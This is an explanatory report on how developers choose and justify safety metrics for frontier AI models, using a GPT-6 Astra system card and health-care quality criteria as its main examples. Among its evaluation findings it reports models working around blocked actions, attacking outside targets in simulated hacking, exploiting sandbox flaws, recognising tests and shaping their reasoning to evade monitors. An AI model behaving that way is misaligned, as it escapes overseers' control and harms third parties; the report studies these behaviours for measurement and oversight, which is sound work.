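# Criteria for selecting safety metrics to report on frontier AI models

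## What safety metrics are and who decides which are published

A safety metric is a defined quantity, with a stated way of measuring it, that a developer reports as evidence about the risks of an AI model or the strength of its safeguards. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, publish dozens of these metrics with a major release, in a document called a model report, system card or model card. Some measure what the model could help a person do, such as repair a failed virology experiment. Others measure how often the model breaks rules, or how well the filters around it stop misuse. No single body decides which metrics to publish. Laws in the European Union and in California require developers to assess severe risks and report on them, but the developer chooses most of the tests, sets most of the pass marks and decides most of what reaches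 the public.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on September 3 with the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. Astra correctly answered 55.78% of a set of virology troubleshooting questions, and OpenAI treats 31% as a warning level. The model looked for a way around a warning or a blocked action in 19% of runs in simulated workplaces. With safeguards switched on, it refused 82.9% of the biology requests that SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risk, had marked for refusal, and it allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones. OpenAI used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours on one portion of its automated red-teaming, in which machines try to break the safeguards.

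A reader worried about biological weapons would also want to know how much further a novice gets in a laboratory with Astra than without it. An uplift study compares people who have a model's help with people who do not. OpenAI mentions earlier uplift studies in wet laboratories and writes that further ones may change its conclusion, but the card's chapter on biological capability contains no uplift result for Astra. OpenAI applies its "High" risk category to the model as a precaution, based largely on written tests. This is reasonable under uncertainty, but the reader still cannot estimate from the 55.78% what a novice could do.

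### Metric, evaluation, benchmark, threshold

An evaluation is the test or study that produces a metric's value. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which testers run the same way on different models. In the virology case, the benchmark is 322 questions by PhD-level virologists. Each question describes a laboratory problem and offers four to ten statements, and the model earns credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. Running Astra on those questions is the evaluation, and the share of questions that earn credit is the metric. The metric differs from the construct, the thing OpenAI wants to learn about, which here is whether the model can help a novice overcome the practical obstacles to making a known pathogen.

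The "stated way of measuring" affects the score, partly through how it treats refusals. OpenAI trains its models to refuse some dangerous questions, and a refusal lowers the plain score even if the model could have answered. OpenAI therefore publishes a second score that counts refusals as successes, as a cautious upper bound. SecureBio instead excludes refused questions, and a pre-release version of Astra scored 57.8% on its virology test. The plain and adjusted scores for the four biology tests that OpenAI uses at its High level are as follows.

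| Test | Warning level | Plain score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA (errors in published protocols) | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished protocols) | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

Astra exceeds two of the four warning levels on the plain scores and three on the adjusted scores, and OpenAI's conclusion uses the adjusted count. The difference comes entirely from the tacit-knowledge test, where the model often refused to answer. OpenAI suspects that this test and TroubleshootingBench are near saturation, meaning that models score too high for the tests to distinguish between them, and may retire both.

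"Threshold" has two meanings in such documents. A capability threshold is a written description of what a model can do. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks, a model reaches High in biology if it can give novices meaningful assistance in creating known threats. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the full engineering cycle without human intervention. An indicative threshold (the "warning level" in the table) is a score on one test that OpenAI takes as a sign that the model may have reached a capability threshold.

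OpenAI set the indicative thresholds in different ways. The 31% comes from a study in which 36 virologists took the test. The expert at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%, which OpenAI rounded up. For a newer test, in which the model predicts how mutations change a human protein, the company chose a score of 0.60 after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It acknowledges that the choice was difficult. The expert percentile is easier to interpret because it compares the model with virologists who took the same test, but neither threshold measures how many more people could make a pathogen.

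### Four kinds of evidence

A capability metric measures what a model can do when testers draw out its full ability, a process called elicitation. Sandbox Bench, an internal OpenAI test, has 22 challenges in which the model must find and exploit flaws in software similar to what the company uses to contain its own systems. Astra succeeded on 10, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded on one. OpenAI describes its capability results as lower bounds because better prompting, extra training or longer runs might draw out more ability. In some biology tests, OpenAI also ran a "helpful-only" version of the model so that trained refusals would not hide what it could do.

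Other metrics measure propensity, which is how often a model does something unwanted when it could do otherwise. The 19% figure for working around warnings is an example. Each run begins just after the model has met a restriction, such as an access error, and any attempt to get around it counts as a failure. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 64% of runs, so 19% is a large improvement. OpenAI notes, however, that the situations are mostly low-stakes and that it ran the test without the outer safeguards that might have stopped the model.

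Propensity rates also vary widely with the situation. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, placed Astra in simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Publishing either figure alone would mislead readers. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported in OpenAI's card that Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting. Because of that awareness, and because it had only three days for testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence in either direction.

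Safeguard metrics measure how well protections stop harmful use or behaviour. They need to cover both dangerous requests blocked and harmless requests allowed, because a system that refused everything would score 100% on the first measure and be useless. SecureBio reports that Astra blocked 82.9% of dangerous requests and allowed 95.3% of harmless ones, compared with 66.2% and 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra therefore blocked more of both kinds. Results also depend on which layer of protection is tested. In one set of jailbreak tests (adversarial prompts that try to get round a model's refusals), OpenAI attacked the model alone, with its production filters off. Astra withstood 98.2% of the attacks in the most severe biology category, compared with 10.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The size of this gap may be misleading, because the attacks came from programs that OpenAI had instructed to defeat its GPT models,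 and the company warns that the older models' scores do not represent ordinary traffic.

The remaining evidence is the company's own records of incidents, staffing, computing and time, which describe the developer's conduct more than the model. One example is the figure of 200,000 GPU-hours, which is incomplete because OpenAI counts only the computing used by the model under attack, not by the attackers. Hours measure effort, but a reader also needs to know the results. OpenAI reports that its searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits, and that it put mitigations in place, but it does not give the number of jailbreaks. Incident records can reveal behavior that tests miss. The card refers several times to the Hugging Face incident of summer 2026, in which earlier OpenAI models that had been given difficult hacking problems attacked systems outside their task.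 OpenAI built one of its new propensity tests in response.

### Who reads the numbers

Regulators have to decide whether a developer has met its legal duties. In the EU, the European Commission can request information, demand access to a general-purpose model or have it recalled from August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Regulators need to know how a developer produced a number, as well as the number itself, because the company may dispute any decision based on it.

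Other developers read model reports to decide which tests to run and how strong their own safeguards should be. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), the EU's guide to complying with its AI Act, lists studies of the capabilities of other models on the market among the ways a company can gather information about a risk. Comparability matters a lot to these readers, so a score on a private test that nobody else can run is of little use to them.

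A business customer faces a narrower decision, such as whether to give the model access to its email and purchasing systems. The virology score doesn't help with that decision. OpenAI ran a more relevant test, which placed Astra in realistic office software with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking files. Under the default policy, which tells the model when to stop and ask for approval, 3.0% of runs ended in some unintended outcome, and the rate for unauthorised transactions was 4.3%. OpenAI deliberately made the tasks adversarial, so a customer should not expect these rates in daily use.

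Members of the public, and the journalists, researchers and legislators who read safety reports on their behalf, decide how far to trust a developer and what rules to ask for. They often have to combine numbers from different parts of a report. For example, OpenAI found that Astra breaks restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol but can better control its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors check for misconduct. On passages of moderate length, Astra followed instructions about the form or content of its reasoning 60.9% of the time, against 16.1% for Sol. *GPT-6 Astra*, a LessWrong forum review of OpenAI's report, calls a smarter model that misbehaves less but hides better "exactly the scary combination". If OpenAI had published only how often the models break restrictions, people outside the company could not have drawn that conclusion.

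### What the law requires and what it leaves open

The EU's rules work through the AI Act and the Code of Practice, which the Commission released on July 10, 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool. Companies that don't sign it have to demonstrate compliance by other means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A signatory whose model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for the gravest large-scale harms, must submit a Safety and Security Model Report before placing the model on the market. The report goes to the AI Office, which supervises such models for the Commission. According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, it covers how the company identified, analysed and mitigated those risks.

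The Code (Samwald et al.) requires signatories to identify systemic risks, including some that an appendix makes compulsory, and to write scenarios for each. Signatories then evaluate the model, estimate the risk and decide whether it is acceptable. They must also run lighter tests throughout the model's life, at trigger points such as a given amount of training computation. But the company proposes the trigger points, risk tiers and acceptance criteria, and must describe and justify them to the AI Office. A company could follow every step and still choose a poor test for a risk, and the AI Office would then have to notice.

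California took a more public approach with Senate Bill 53, which was enacted on September 29, 2025 and carries civil penalties for violations (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model (Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation*, 2025). Much of the report is descriptive, covering the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use (Mayer Brown, 2025). Large frontier developers must also include their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their own published safety framework.

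Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts California's law with Europe, where comparable disclosures go directly to regulators. California also handles some matters confidentially. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. The deadline for reporting a critical safety incident is 15 days, according to Morrison Foerster.

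California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* leaves the choice of safety metrics to developers. A system card that contains the required information counts as compliance, and developers are "encouraged, but not required" to match the industry's best practice in what they disclose. Large developers also define, in their own frameworks, the thresholds against which they assess their models. A company must report the results of its assessments, but it can choose whether to base them on a multiple-choice test or a laboratory trial.

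In practice, the developer chooses which safety metrics to publish, under some outside pressure. Evaluators such as SecureBio and the UK AI Security Institute run their own tests, and the card includes summaries of their findings. OpenAI bases the card's account of its safeguards on a longer internal report, which its Safety Advisory Group and leadership used in approving the launch. It withholds that report partly because the details could help attackers. OpenAI also changed the card within three weeks of release, removing one comparison plot to reduce confusion, revising its definition of one behaviour and correcting a set of health scores that a misconfigured test had produced. The company decided on these changes itself and logged each one openly.

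Outsiders and developers can use four criteria, which come from the measurement of health-care quality, to argue about which metrics to publish. A metric is relevant if its value bears on a harm the model could plausibly cause and on a decision that some reader has to make. It is scientifically sound if repeated measurement gives nearly the same value and that value reflects the property in question. It is feasible if the developer can produce it with the time, money and expertise available and can publish it without creating a new danger. The fourth criterion, comprehensiveness, applies to the whole set of metrics, which should cover every important risk and every kind of evidence needed to judge it.

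## Where the criteria come from

American health care used the criteria of relevance, scientific soundness and feasibility long before frontier AI models existed. The National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA), a US nonprofit, uses them as headings for the "desirable attributes" of measures in HEDIS, the Healthcare Effectiveness Data and Information Set. HEDIS lets purchasers and patients compare health plans on measures such as colorectal cancer screening. Barton's *An Orientation to NCQA and HEDIS* reports that more than 90% of American health plans use it. HEDIS had 92 measures in 2020–2021, and plans that reported audited results had 191 million members in 2019.

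The National Academies Press' *Quality Measure Selection Criteria* reproduces the full list of attributes as it stood in 2000.

| Criterion | HEDIS attributes |
|---|---|
| Relevance | Meaningful to consumers, purchasers or health systems; important for health; important financially; encourages cost-effective care; strategically important; within the health system's control; varies between systems; leaves room for improvement |
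| Scientific soundness | Clinical evidence; reproducibility; validity; accuracy; adjustment for differences between patients; comparability of data sources |
| Feasibility | Precise specification; reasonable cost; confidentiality; data available in time; auditability |

Clinical evidence here means evidence that what the measure counts, such as a treatment, affects patient outcomes. A measure is valid if it makes sense on its face, agrees with other measures of the same thing and captures something meaningful about care. Its cost is reasonable if measuring is cheap or leads to improvements that justify the expense. It is auditable if an audit would detect any manipulation.

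Whether an attribute matters can depend on what the measure is for. NCQA asks for wide variation between health systems only if the measure's main purpose is to tell them apart. Similarly, an AI test on which every current model scores zero doesn't help a customer choose between models, but it may be very useful to a regulator who wants to know whether any model has the tested capability.

### Ten criteria for a measure and three for the set

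A 1999 US law made the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) responsible for a national data set on the quality of care. The Institute of Medicine's *Envisioning the National Health Care Quality Report* (2001) advised AHRQ on how to choose the measures. A committee at the Institute compared other groups' lists of criteria, which ranged in length from six criteria to the 19 used by HEDIS. Relevance was the only criterion on every list. The committee then chose ten criteria for single measures and acknowledged in a footnote that its definitions drew on HEDIS.

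Three of the ten concern importance, the committee's name for what HEDIS calls relevance. They cover how much the problem affects health, whether policy makers and consumers care about it, and whether the health-care system can do anything about it. Injuries from car accidents, for example, would make a poor measure of health care even though they were the leading cause of death among young adults, because most of the remedies, such as safer cars and lower speed limits, lie outside medicine.

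The soundness criteria are validity, reliability and an explicit evidence base. A reliable measure gives the same result for the same population whoever does the measuring, so that a change in the number reflects a change in care rather than a new definition or a small sample. The evidence can come from randomised trials, observational studies or a formal review by an expert panel. To judge feasibility, the committee asked whether the measure was already in use, whether data existed nationwide, what collecting the data would cost, and whether the data allowed comparisons between groups of patients.

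The HEDIS attributes apply to one measure at a time. The committee added balance, comprehensiveness and robustness as criteria for the set as a whole. A balanced set covers areas where care is usually good as well as areas where it often fails. A comprehensive set gives "a complete and thorough picture of the quality of care being delivered". If a set is robust, the verdict on safety in a given year should change only when care does, not just because someone added a measure.

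The committee used a grid to make comprehensiveness checkable. It crossed four components of quality (safety, effectiveness, patient-centredness and timeliness) with four things people need from health care: staying healthy, getting better, living with illness and coping with the end of life. The committee wanted a reasonable spread of measures over these categories, including ones for which nobody yet had data. Without such a grid, a list of measures can look complete simply because it is long. A presidential advisory commission had already proposed in 1998 that a set of measures should address the full spectrum of care, include several types of measure and avoid redundancy.

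The committee also advised against structural measures, which describe an organisation's features rather than what it does for patients, because most are only weakly linked to outcomes. OpenAI's count of GPU-hours spent on red-teaming has a similar weakness.

According to the Institute of Medicine's *Future Directions for the National Healthcare Quality and Disparities Reports* (2010), a working group of federal health agencies started with more than 600 candidate measures. It applied the criteria of importance, soundness and feasibility, mapped the candidates onto the components of quality, picked out clinically important conditions, and ended up with about 140 measures. But 97 of the 147 measures in the first published edition concerned effectiveness, although the agency's written criteria included comprehensiveness. The Institute of Medicine noted that the availability of data inside the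 federal health department had influenced the selection.

### Importance and soundness before feasibility

The 2001 committee ranked its criteria, asking evaluators to consider importance and scientific soundness before feasibility. A measure that was important and sound but not yet feasible deserved further consideration and might even go into the data set. A measure that addressed no important problem did not qualify, even if it was sound and feasible. The committee pointed out that feasibility can improve with time. About a third of the original objectives in Healthy People 2000, a federal health programme, were not measurable in 1990, but data existed for most of those by the end of the decade.

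The National Quality Forum, a nonprofit that endorsed health-care measures, turned this ranking into a stricter procedure. HHS, the US health department, awarded the Forum its federal contract for work on performance measurement in 2009, 2012 and 2017. The National Quality Forum's *Measure Evaluation Criteria and Guidance for Evaluating Measures for Endorsement* (2021) has evaluators take the criteria in a fixed order:

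1. Importance. There must be evidence behind the measure, and a gap between actual and desirable care.
2. Scientific acceptability. The measure must be both reliable and valid.
3. Feasibility. Organisations should be able to collect the data without undue burden.
4. Usability and use. Somebody should be using the results, or be able to.
5. Comparison with related or competing measures.

The first two are must-pass criteria. If a measure doesn't meet the minimum for either, the Forum cannot recommend it and evaluators don't assess the other criteria. Feasibility is judged by degree. Use becomes must-pass only when a measure comes up for renewal.

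To see why the order matters, suppose evaluators instead gave each measure 1 to 5 points for importance, soundness and feasibility and added them up. A measure taken from billing records might score 4, 1 and 5, for a total of 10. A measure that needed a costly survey might score 5, 3 and 1, for a total of 9. The billing measure would win although it hardly measures what it claims to, because convenience made up for the missing validity. With a minimum of 3 on soundness, it drops out before anyone asks how cheap it is. The survey measure survives, and the remaining question is whether someone will pay for it. (The same rule can settle conflicts between AI metrics, though not without difficulties of its own.)

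Under a must-pass rule, the heading a requirement comes under also matters, and health-care lists differ on this. HEDIS and the National Quality Measures Clearinghouse's *Desirable Attributes of a Quality Measure* put precise specification under feasibility. The National Quality Forum puts it under reliability, where a vague definition can disqualify a measure. HEDIS also puts auditability under feasibility, so evaluators following the Forum's order would consider it late. That seems wrong for AI, where developers run many of the tests on their own models and report the scores themselves. There is a good case for judging a metric less sound if no outsider could detect a manipulated score.

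The National Quality Forum was stricter about soundness than the Institute of Medicine's 2001 committee had been. The committee called its criteria ideals and was willing to include an important measure while researchers were still gathering evidence for it. The Forum's *Measure Evaluation Criteria* (2013) allowed time-limited endorsement of an untested measure only if no endorsed measure covered the topic, a critical deadline such as a legal mandate was approaching, the measure was not complex, and its owner would finish testing within 12 months. By 2021 the Forum had dropped this option, although some electronic measures could still get approval for trial use.

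AHRQ's *Key Questions When Choosing Health Care Quality Measures* calls endorsement by the National Quality Forum the easiest way to determine whether a measure is good. The report writer still has to judge whether the measure suits the audience. According to CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, the research organisation Battelle now holds the federal endorsement role. Its criteria are importance, scientific acceptability, feasibility, and usability and use, with equity optional.

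### Criteria lists written for AI

No AI document seems to state relevance, soundness, feasibility and comprehensiveness together as criteria for choosing metrics, but several include some of them. The fullest list is in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that plan and act through software tools. Its measurement principles are validity, reliability, reproducibility, coverage and statistical power. Qi and colleagues define validity as targeting the intended harm, which is part of relevance. Coverage means testing under unusual, adversarial and long-running conditions. This is narrower than comprehensiveness, because a developer could satisfy it for hacking while publishing nothing about biology. Feasibility comes up elsewhere in the survey, for instance where Qi and colleagues call exhaustive testing of long action sequences intractable,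 but it isn't one of the principles.

Other lists are narrower. *The Quest for Reliable Metrics of Responsible AI* (2025) poses five questions about a metric's mathematics, such as which inputs produce its highest and lowest scores. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of safety benchmarks, makes recommendations about definitions, coverage and upkeep. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes ways to track how far AI is taking over AI research, and recommends metrics to companies and governments based partly on how much effort each takes. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026) reports on a workshop whose participants wanted metrics that suit the purpose and context and make sense to different groups of people.

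A dash in the table means that the list itself has no such item, even if the document discusses the matter elsewhere.

| List | Relevance | Scientific soundness | Feasibility | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Targets the intended harm | Reliability, reproducibility, statistical power | – | Range of test conditions |
| *The Quest for Reliable Metrics of Responsible AI* | – | Valid inputs, range, extremes, sensitivity | – | Overlap with existing metrics |
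| *AISafetyBenchExplorer* | – | Exact definitions, judges and aggregation rules | Upkeep of the benchmark | Audits of languages covered and of redundancy |
| *Measuring AI R&D Automation* | Matched to companies or governments | – | Effort required | – |
| *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* | Fit for purpose and context, understandable | – | – | – |

These lists cover soundness in the most detail, perhaps because researchers wrote them and can examine soundness on their own. Feasibility depends on a developer's staff, schedule and confidential information, which outsiders rarely see.

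AI researchers who name the sources of their criteria tend to name fields other than health care, so the resemblance to the health-care lists doesn't show that they borrowed from them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades twelve developers' safety policies, not their metrics, against 65 criteria, and explicitly adapts practices from nuclear power, aviation and finance. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 benchmarks using ideas from engineering and theories of risk. *The Quest for Reliable Metrics of Responsible AI* generalises from work on fairness in recommender systems. People choosing measures probably run into the same few problems in any field. The health-care lists are useful mainly because their authors had to apply them to hundreds of real measures.

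### How far the analogy holds

The four criteria, and the practice of putting feasibility after soundness, can apply outside medicine. But health-care measures meet the criteria partly because of conditions that AI developers mostly lack.

A HEDIS rate describes care that real patients received, and for some measures the denominator is every eligible member of the plan. Testers of AI models, by contrast, usually invent the situations they count. The UK AI Security Institute's two very different rates for Astra's attacks on outside targets may both be repeatable, but neither measures how often Astra would attack anyone in ordinary use, because the institute chose the instructions rather than sampling them from real requests.

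Medicine also has outcomes to check its measures against. Researchers can find out whether giving aspirin after a heart attack prevents deaths because heart attacks are common. No comparable record exists of novices who tried to make a pathogen with and without a given model. The National Quality Forum faced a mild version of this problem with rare events. It wrote in 2013 that such events generally give too little information to guide improvement or tell providers apart, though it accepted public counts of serious events where the proper comparison is zero. Its evidence requirement, read strictly, might exclude most of the capability metrics in a model report. For these metrics, the 2001 committee's willingness to publish important measures while the evidence develops looks like the better guide, provided the developer says how weak the evidence is.

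The HEDIS timetable is also hard to apply to frontier models. A new measure goes through selection, development and public comment, and NCQA analyses a first year of results before it decides whether to publish any. A frontier model often has a successor within months, so a developer that followed this timetable would often be publishing first results for a model it had already replaced. Tests also become less useful as models saturate them. If OpenAI retires the two biology tests that it suspects are near saturation, it will break the comparison with earlier models, which is the kind of disruption the robustness criterion is supposed to prevent.

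Health care had to build its stable definitions and audits, and AI developers could do the same. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* found that metrics with the same familiar name often have incompatible definitions, use different kinds of judge and combine scores in different ways. The catalogue recommends a shared registry of exact definitions, which would do much of what HEDIS specifications do. On audits, *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) takes the example of a developer's claim that its model poses low risk to critical infrastructure. Such a claim typically has gaps that are not inherent in the technology: a vague methodology, testers who all work for the developer, and no independent access.

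However, audits would not deal with a model that recognises the test. Health plans know which measures NCQA will publish, and some will try to look better than they are. But to earn a high score on cancer screening honestly, a plan has to screen people, which benefits patients whatever its motive. A model that behaves well because it has noticed the test may behave differently afterwards. In Apollo Research's tests, Astra's reasoning often showed awareness of being tested, so an auditor could confirm every entry in Apollo's logs without learning how Astra behaves when it takes a situation to be real.

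## Relevance: does the metric bear on a harm and a decision?

Relevance concerns whether a metric measures the right property, and scientific soundness, which includes construct validity, concerns whether the number tracks that property. For example, a developer can count the GPU-hours spent on red-teaming very accurately and still be measuring the wrong thing. The result of an uplift study is plainly worth knowing but hard to get right.

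*Measuring the right thing* (Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, 2025) separates the two questions in the same way. It points out that people often miss an AI system's harms because they weren't looking in the right place. Facial recognition systems, for example, were far less accurate on darker-skinned faces for years before anyone noticed. A correct figure for overall accuracy could have hidden this.

### From a threat to a metric

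To show that a metric bears on a harm, a developer needs a threat model, a step-by-step account of how the harm could come about. The industry practice set out in Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an association of AI developers, is to look for bottlenecks, the steps at which most attempts would fail. For biological misuse, in general terms, the chain might run as follows:

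1. Threat scenario: a person with little training tries to make a known pathogen and cause an outbreak.
2. Bottleneck: experts judge that such a person would probably fail at the laboratory work.
3. Ability: a model that can work out why an experiment failed would remove much of that obstacle.
4. Metric: the share of virology troubleshooting questions that the model answers correctly.

If the experts are right about the bottleneck, a low score is more informative than a high one. An attacker cannot skip the bottleneck step, so a model that cannot help with it does not make the attack possible, whatever its other abilities. A high score indicates that the model can help with that step, but other obstacles may remain. The Frontier Model Forum therefore treats the lack of a bottleneck ability as evidence that the risk is low even without safeguards. If a model can help with every known bottleneck,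 developers may add safeguards or run more demanding tests. Astra's high virology score removes one reason to think the risk is low, but it does not show that a novice would succeed.

If the experts are wrong about the bottleneck, a low score is falsely reassuring. A model might fail a test of devising new biological threats and still help an attacker in a way nobody tested. Attackers can also combine two models with complementary strengths, or use tools that came out after the test. Yu and colleagues use measurement theory to point out that some safety benchmark scores depend on chains of proxies that the benchmarks' makers assumed were valid without justification.

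Testers can rely on fewer assumptions about how a result relates to real harm by running an uplift study on a simulated threat, in which novices attempt a harmless version of the core steps. They then don't have to guess which step is the bottleneck, but they still have to judge how closely the simulation resembles a real attempt.

Model reports don't always let a reader see how a metric bears on a harm and a decision. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks. Its first three items are the threat model, the results that would rule a dangerous capability in or out, and a sample question. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google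 DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the reports included a sample question. Anthropic's described a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons but didn't make clear whether they tested planning or factual recall. The difference matters a lot for relevance, because a search engine already supplies many facts, whereas help with planning might remove a bottleneck.

### Would any result change what someone does?

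Even with a convincing threat model, a metric is useful only if some plausible result would change what some reader does. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends specifying, before building an evaluation, which decisions will depend on it.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is over a capability threshold. It has a test that comes out positive for 90% of models that are over the threshold (a sensitivity of 0.9) and negative for 80% of models that are not (a specificity of 0.8). Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would be over the threshold, and 90 of those would test positive. Of the other 900, 180 would also test positive. So 90 of the 270 models that test positive are over the threshold, and a positive result raises the probability from 10% to 33%. Of the 730 models that test negative, 10 are over the threshold, so a negative result lowers the probability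 from 10% to 1.4%.

Suppose the developer's rule is to add stronger safeguards whenever the probability is above 20%. The developer would then add them only after a positive result, so the test is relevant. With a 50% threshold, the developer would not add them whatever the result, so the test would be irrelevant to this decision. It would also be irrelevant with a 1% threshold, because the developer would add the safeguards even after a negative result. The test is relevant for any threshold between 1.4% and 33%.

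The same numbers can be used to calculate the most the developer should pay for the test. A 20% rule makes sense if the harm would cost five times as much as the safeguards and the safeguards would prevent it entirely. If the safeguards cost 1 unit, a developer without the test skips them and faces an expected loss of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. With the test, it has a 27% chance of paying for safeguards and a 1% chance of missing a dangerous model, for an expected loss of 0.27 + 0.01 × 5 = 0.32. The developer should therefore pay at most 0.5 − 0.32 = 0.18 for the test, a bit less than a fifth of the cost of the safeguards.

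Nobody can do this calculation properly for a real virology benchmark, because finding its sensitivity would require a collection of models already known to be over the threshold. But a developer can still state in advance which score would lead to which action. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes this in its reporting checklist, with examples such as cancelling a launch, redesigning the system or monitoring it more closely. Reed and colleagues found that none of the three reports from 2025 stated concretely what evidence would have overturned the developer's conclusions, so readers can't tell whether the tests could have made any difference.

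Saturated tests usually fail the decision test. Suppose the test above has become so easy that 99% of models over the threshold pass it, and so do 95% of those below. A pass then raises the probability that a model is over the threshold from 10% to only 10.4%. A fail would lower it to 2.2%, but fewer than one model in 20 would fail, and a fail wouldn't change the decision because the developer already wasn't going to add safeguards at 10%.

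OpenAI's o3 report may include a test that was too easy to distinguish two models. On a version of the virology test in which the model picks a single answer, o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio later gave both models the harder version, in which they have to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have reached its ceiling. Someone using the single-answer scores to decide whether o3 needed stronger safeguards than o1 would have seen no difference between them.

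A metric can inform development decisions as well as launch decisions. *From More to Better* (2026) gives the example of a debugging test that helps developers fix a weakness in a coding agent, and contrasts it with "guardrail" evaluations, where a rare but damaging failure may block a launch even if average quality has improved. It also warns that every added evaluation makes the results harder to interpret as a whole.

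Somebody also has to be able to act on the metric. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) studies a company whose evaluations of its AI agents produced findings every two weeks for five months, while the production system changed three times. The company seems to have made fewer fixes than it had findings, though it may have bundled its changes into a few releases. Benchmark developers are often poorly placed to judge whether anyone can act on their results. Safety-benchmark developers who took part in *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) often had no feedback on how anyone was using their work.

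### Why publishing every metric doesn't settle the choice

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp argue that a developer can't avoid the problem just by publishing every available metric and letting readers choose. Their main example is a bank that uses an AI system to approve loans. To check that the system is fair, the bank could compare approval rates, true positive rates or false positive rates between groups, where a false positive is an approved loan that the borrower can't repay. Mathematicians have shown that it is almost always impossible to optimise all such measures at once, so even with all the numbers, the bank still has to decide which of them should count.

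In a hypothetical example of this conflict, two groups have 100 applicants each, and the bank knows in advance that 60 people in the first group and 40 in the second would repay. If it lends to exactly those people, nobody defaults, but the approval rates are 60% and 40%. If it approves 50 from each group to equalise the rates, ten people in the second group get loans they can't repay, and ten in the first are refused loans they could have repaid. A full table of metrics would describe both policies accurately, but the bank could not determine from it which policy is fairer.

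Buijsman and Veluwenkamp propose to justify the choice in two steps. First, the assessor takes a broad concept, such as fairness, and picks the conception, or specific interpretation, that best serves the purpose of having the concept in that setting. Second, the assessor breaks that conception down into things that can be measured. For the loans, they draw on earlier work by Buijsman that adopts John Rawls's view that inequalities should benefit the worst-off. Simulations suggest that defaults harm borrowers far more than any other outcome, so the bank should monitor the false positive rate. In medical diagnosis, the same reasoning may favor monitoring false negatives, because a patient whose illness is missed goes without treatment.

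Safety is a similarly broad concept. "Biologically safe" could mean that a model doesn't help novices make known threats, or that it doesn't help experts develop new ones. OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds correspond roughly to these two meanings. Troubleshooting questions are a fairly good test of the first but a much weaker test of the second, which involves designing something that doesn't exist yet.

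This approach shifts some of the disagreement from metrics to conceptions, since people with different conceptions will choose different metrics. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp acknowledge this and expect the choice between conceptions to remain difficult in practice, so they say assessors should at least state which one they adopted and why. This modest requirement gives critics a stated reason to dispute, which a table of 40 scores does not. It would also make it harder for a company to choose metrics because they look good, a practice Buijsman and Veluwenkamp compare to greenwashing.

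### Before and after safeguards

In almost every model report, developers must decide whether to test a model with or without its safeguards. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that the two kinds of test measure different things. Testing a version that refuses nothing shows roughly how much harm an attacker could do after jailbreaking the model, stealing its weights or retraining it to remove the refusals. Testing the safeguarded version shows how much harm an attacker could do with the product as released. Both results are lower bounds, because better elicitation may reveal more ability and new jailbreaks may reveal more gaps in the safeguards.

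Bowen and colleagues combine the results into four cases.

| | Model reliably refuses dangerous requests | Model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous capability found | Probably safe to release, even with open weights | May be safe now, but needs better safeguards before a more capable successor |
| Dangerous capability found | May be safe behind a restricted interface if the weights are secure | Not ready for any deployment |

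A single result tells the reader only the row or only the column, but the decision depends on the cell.

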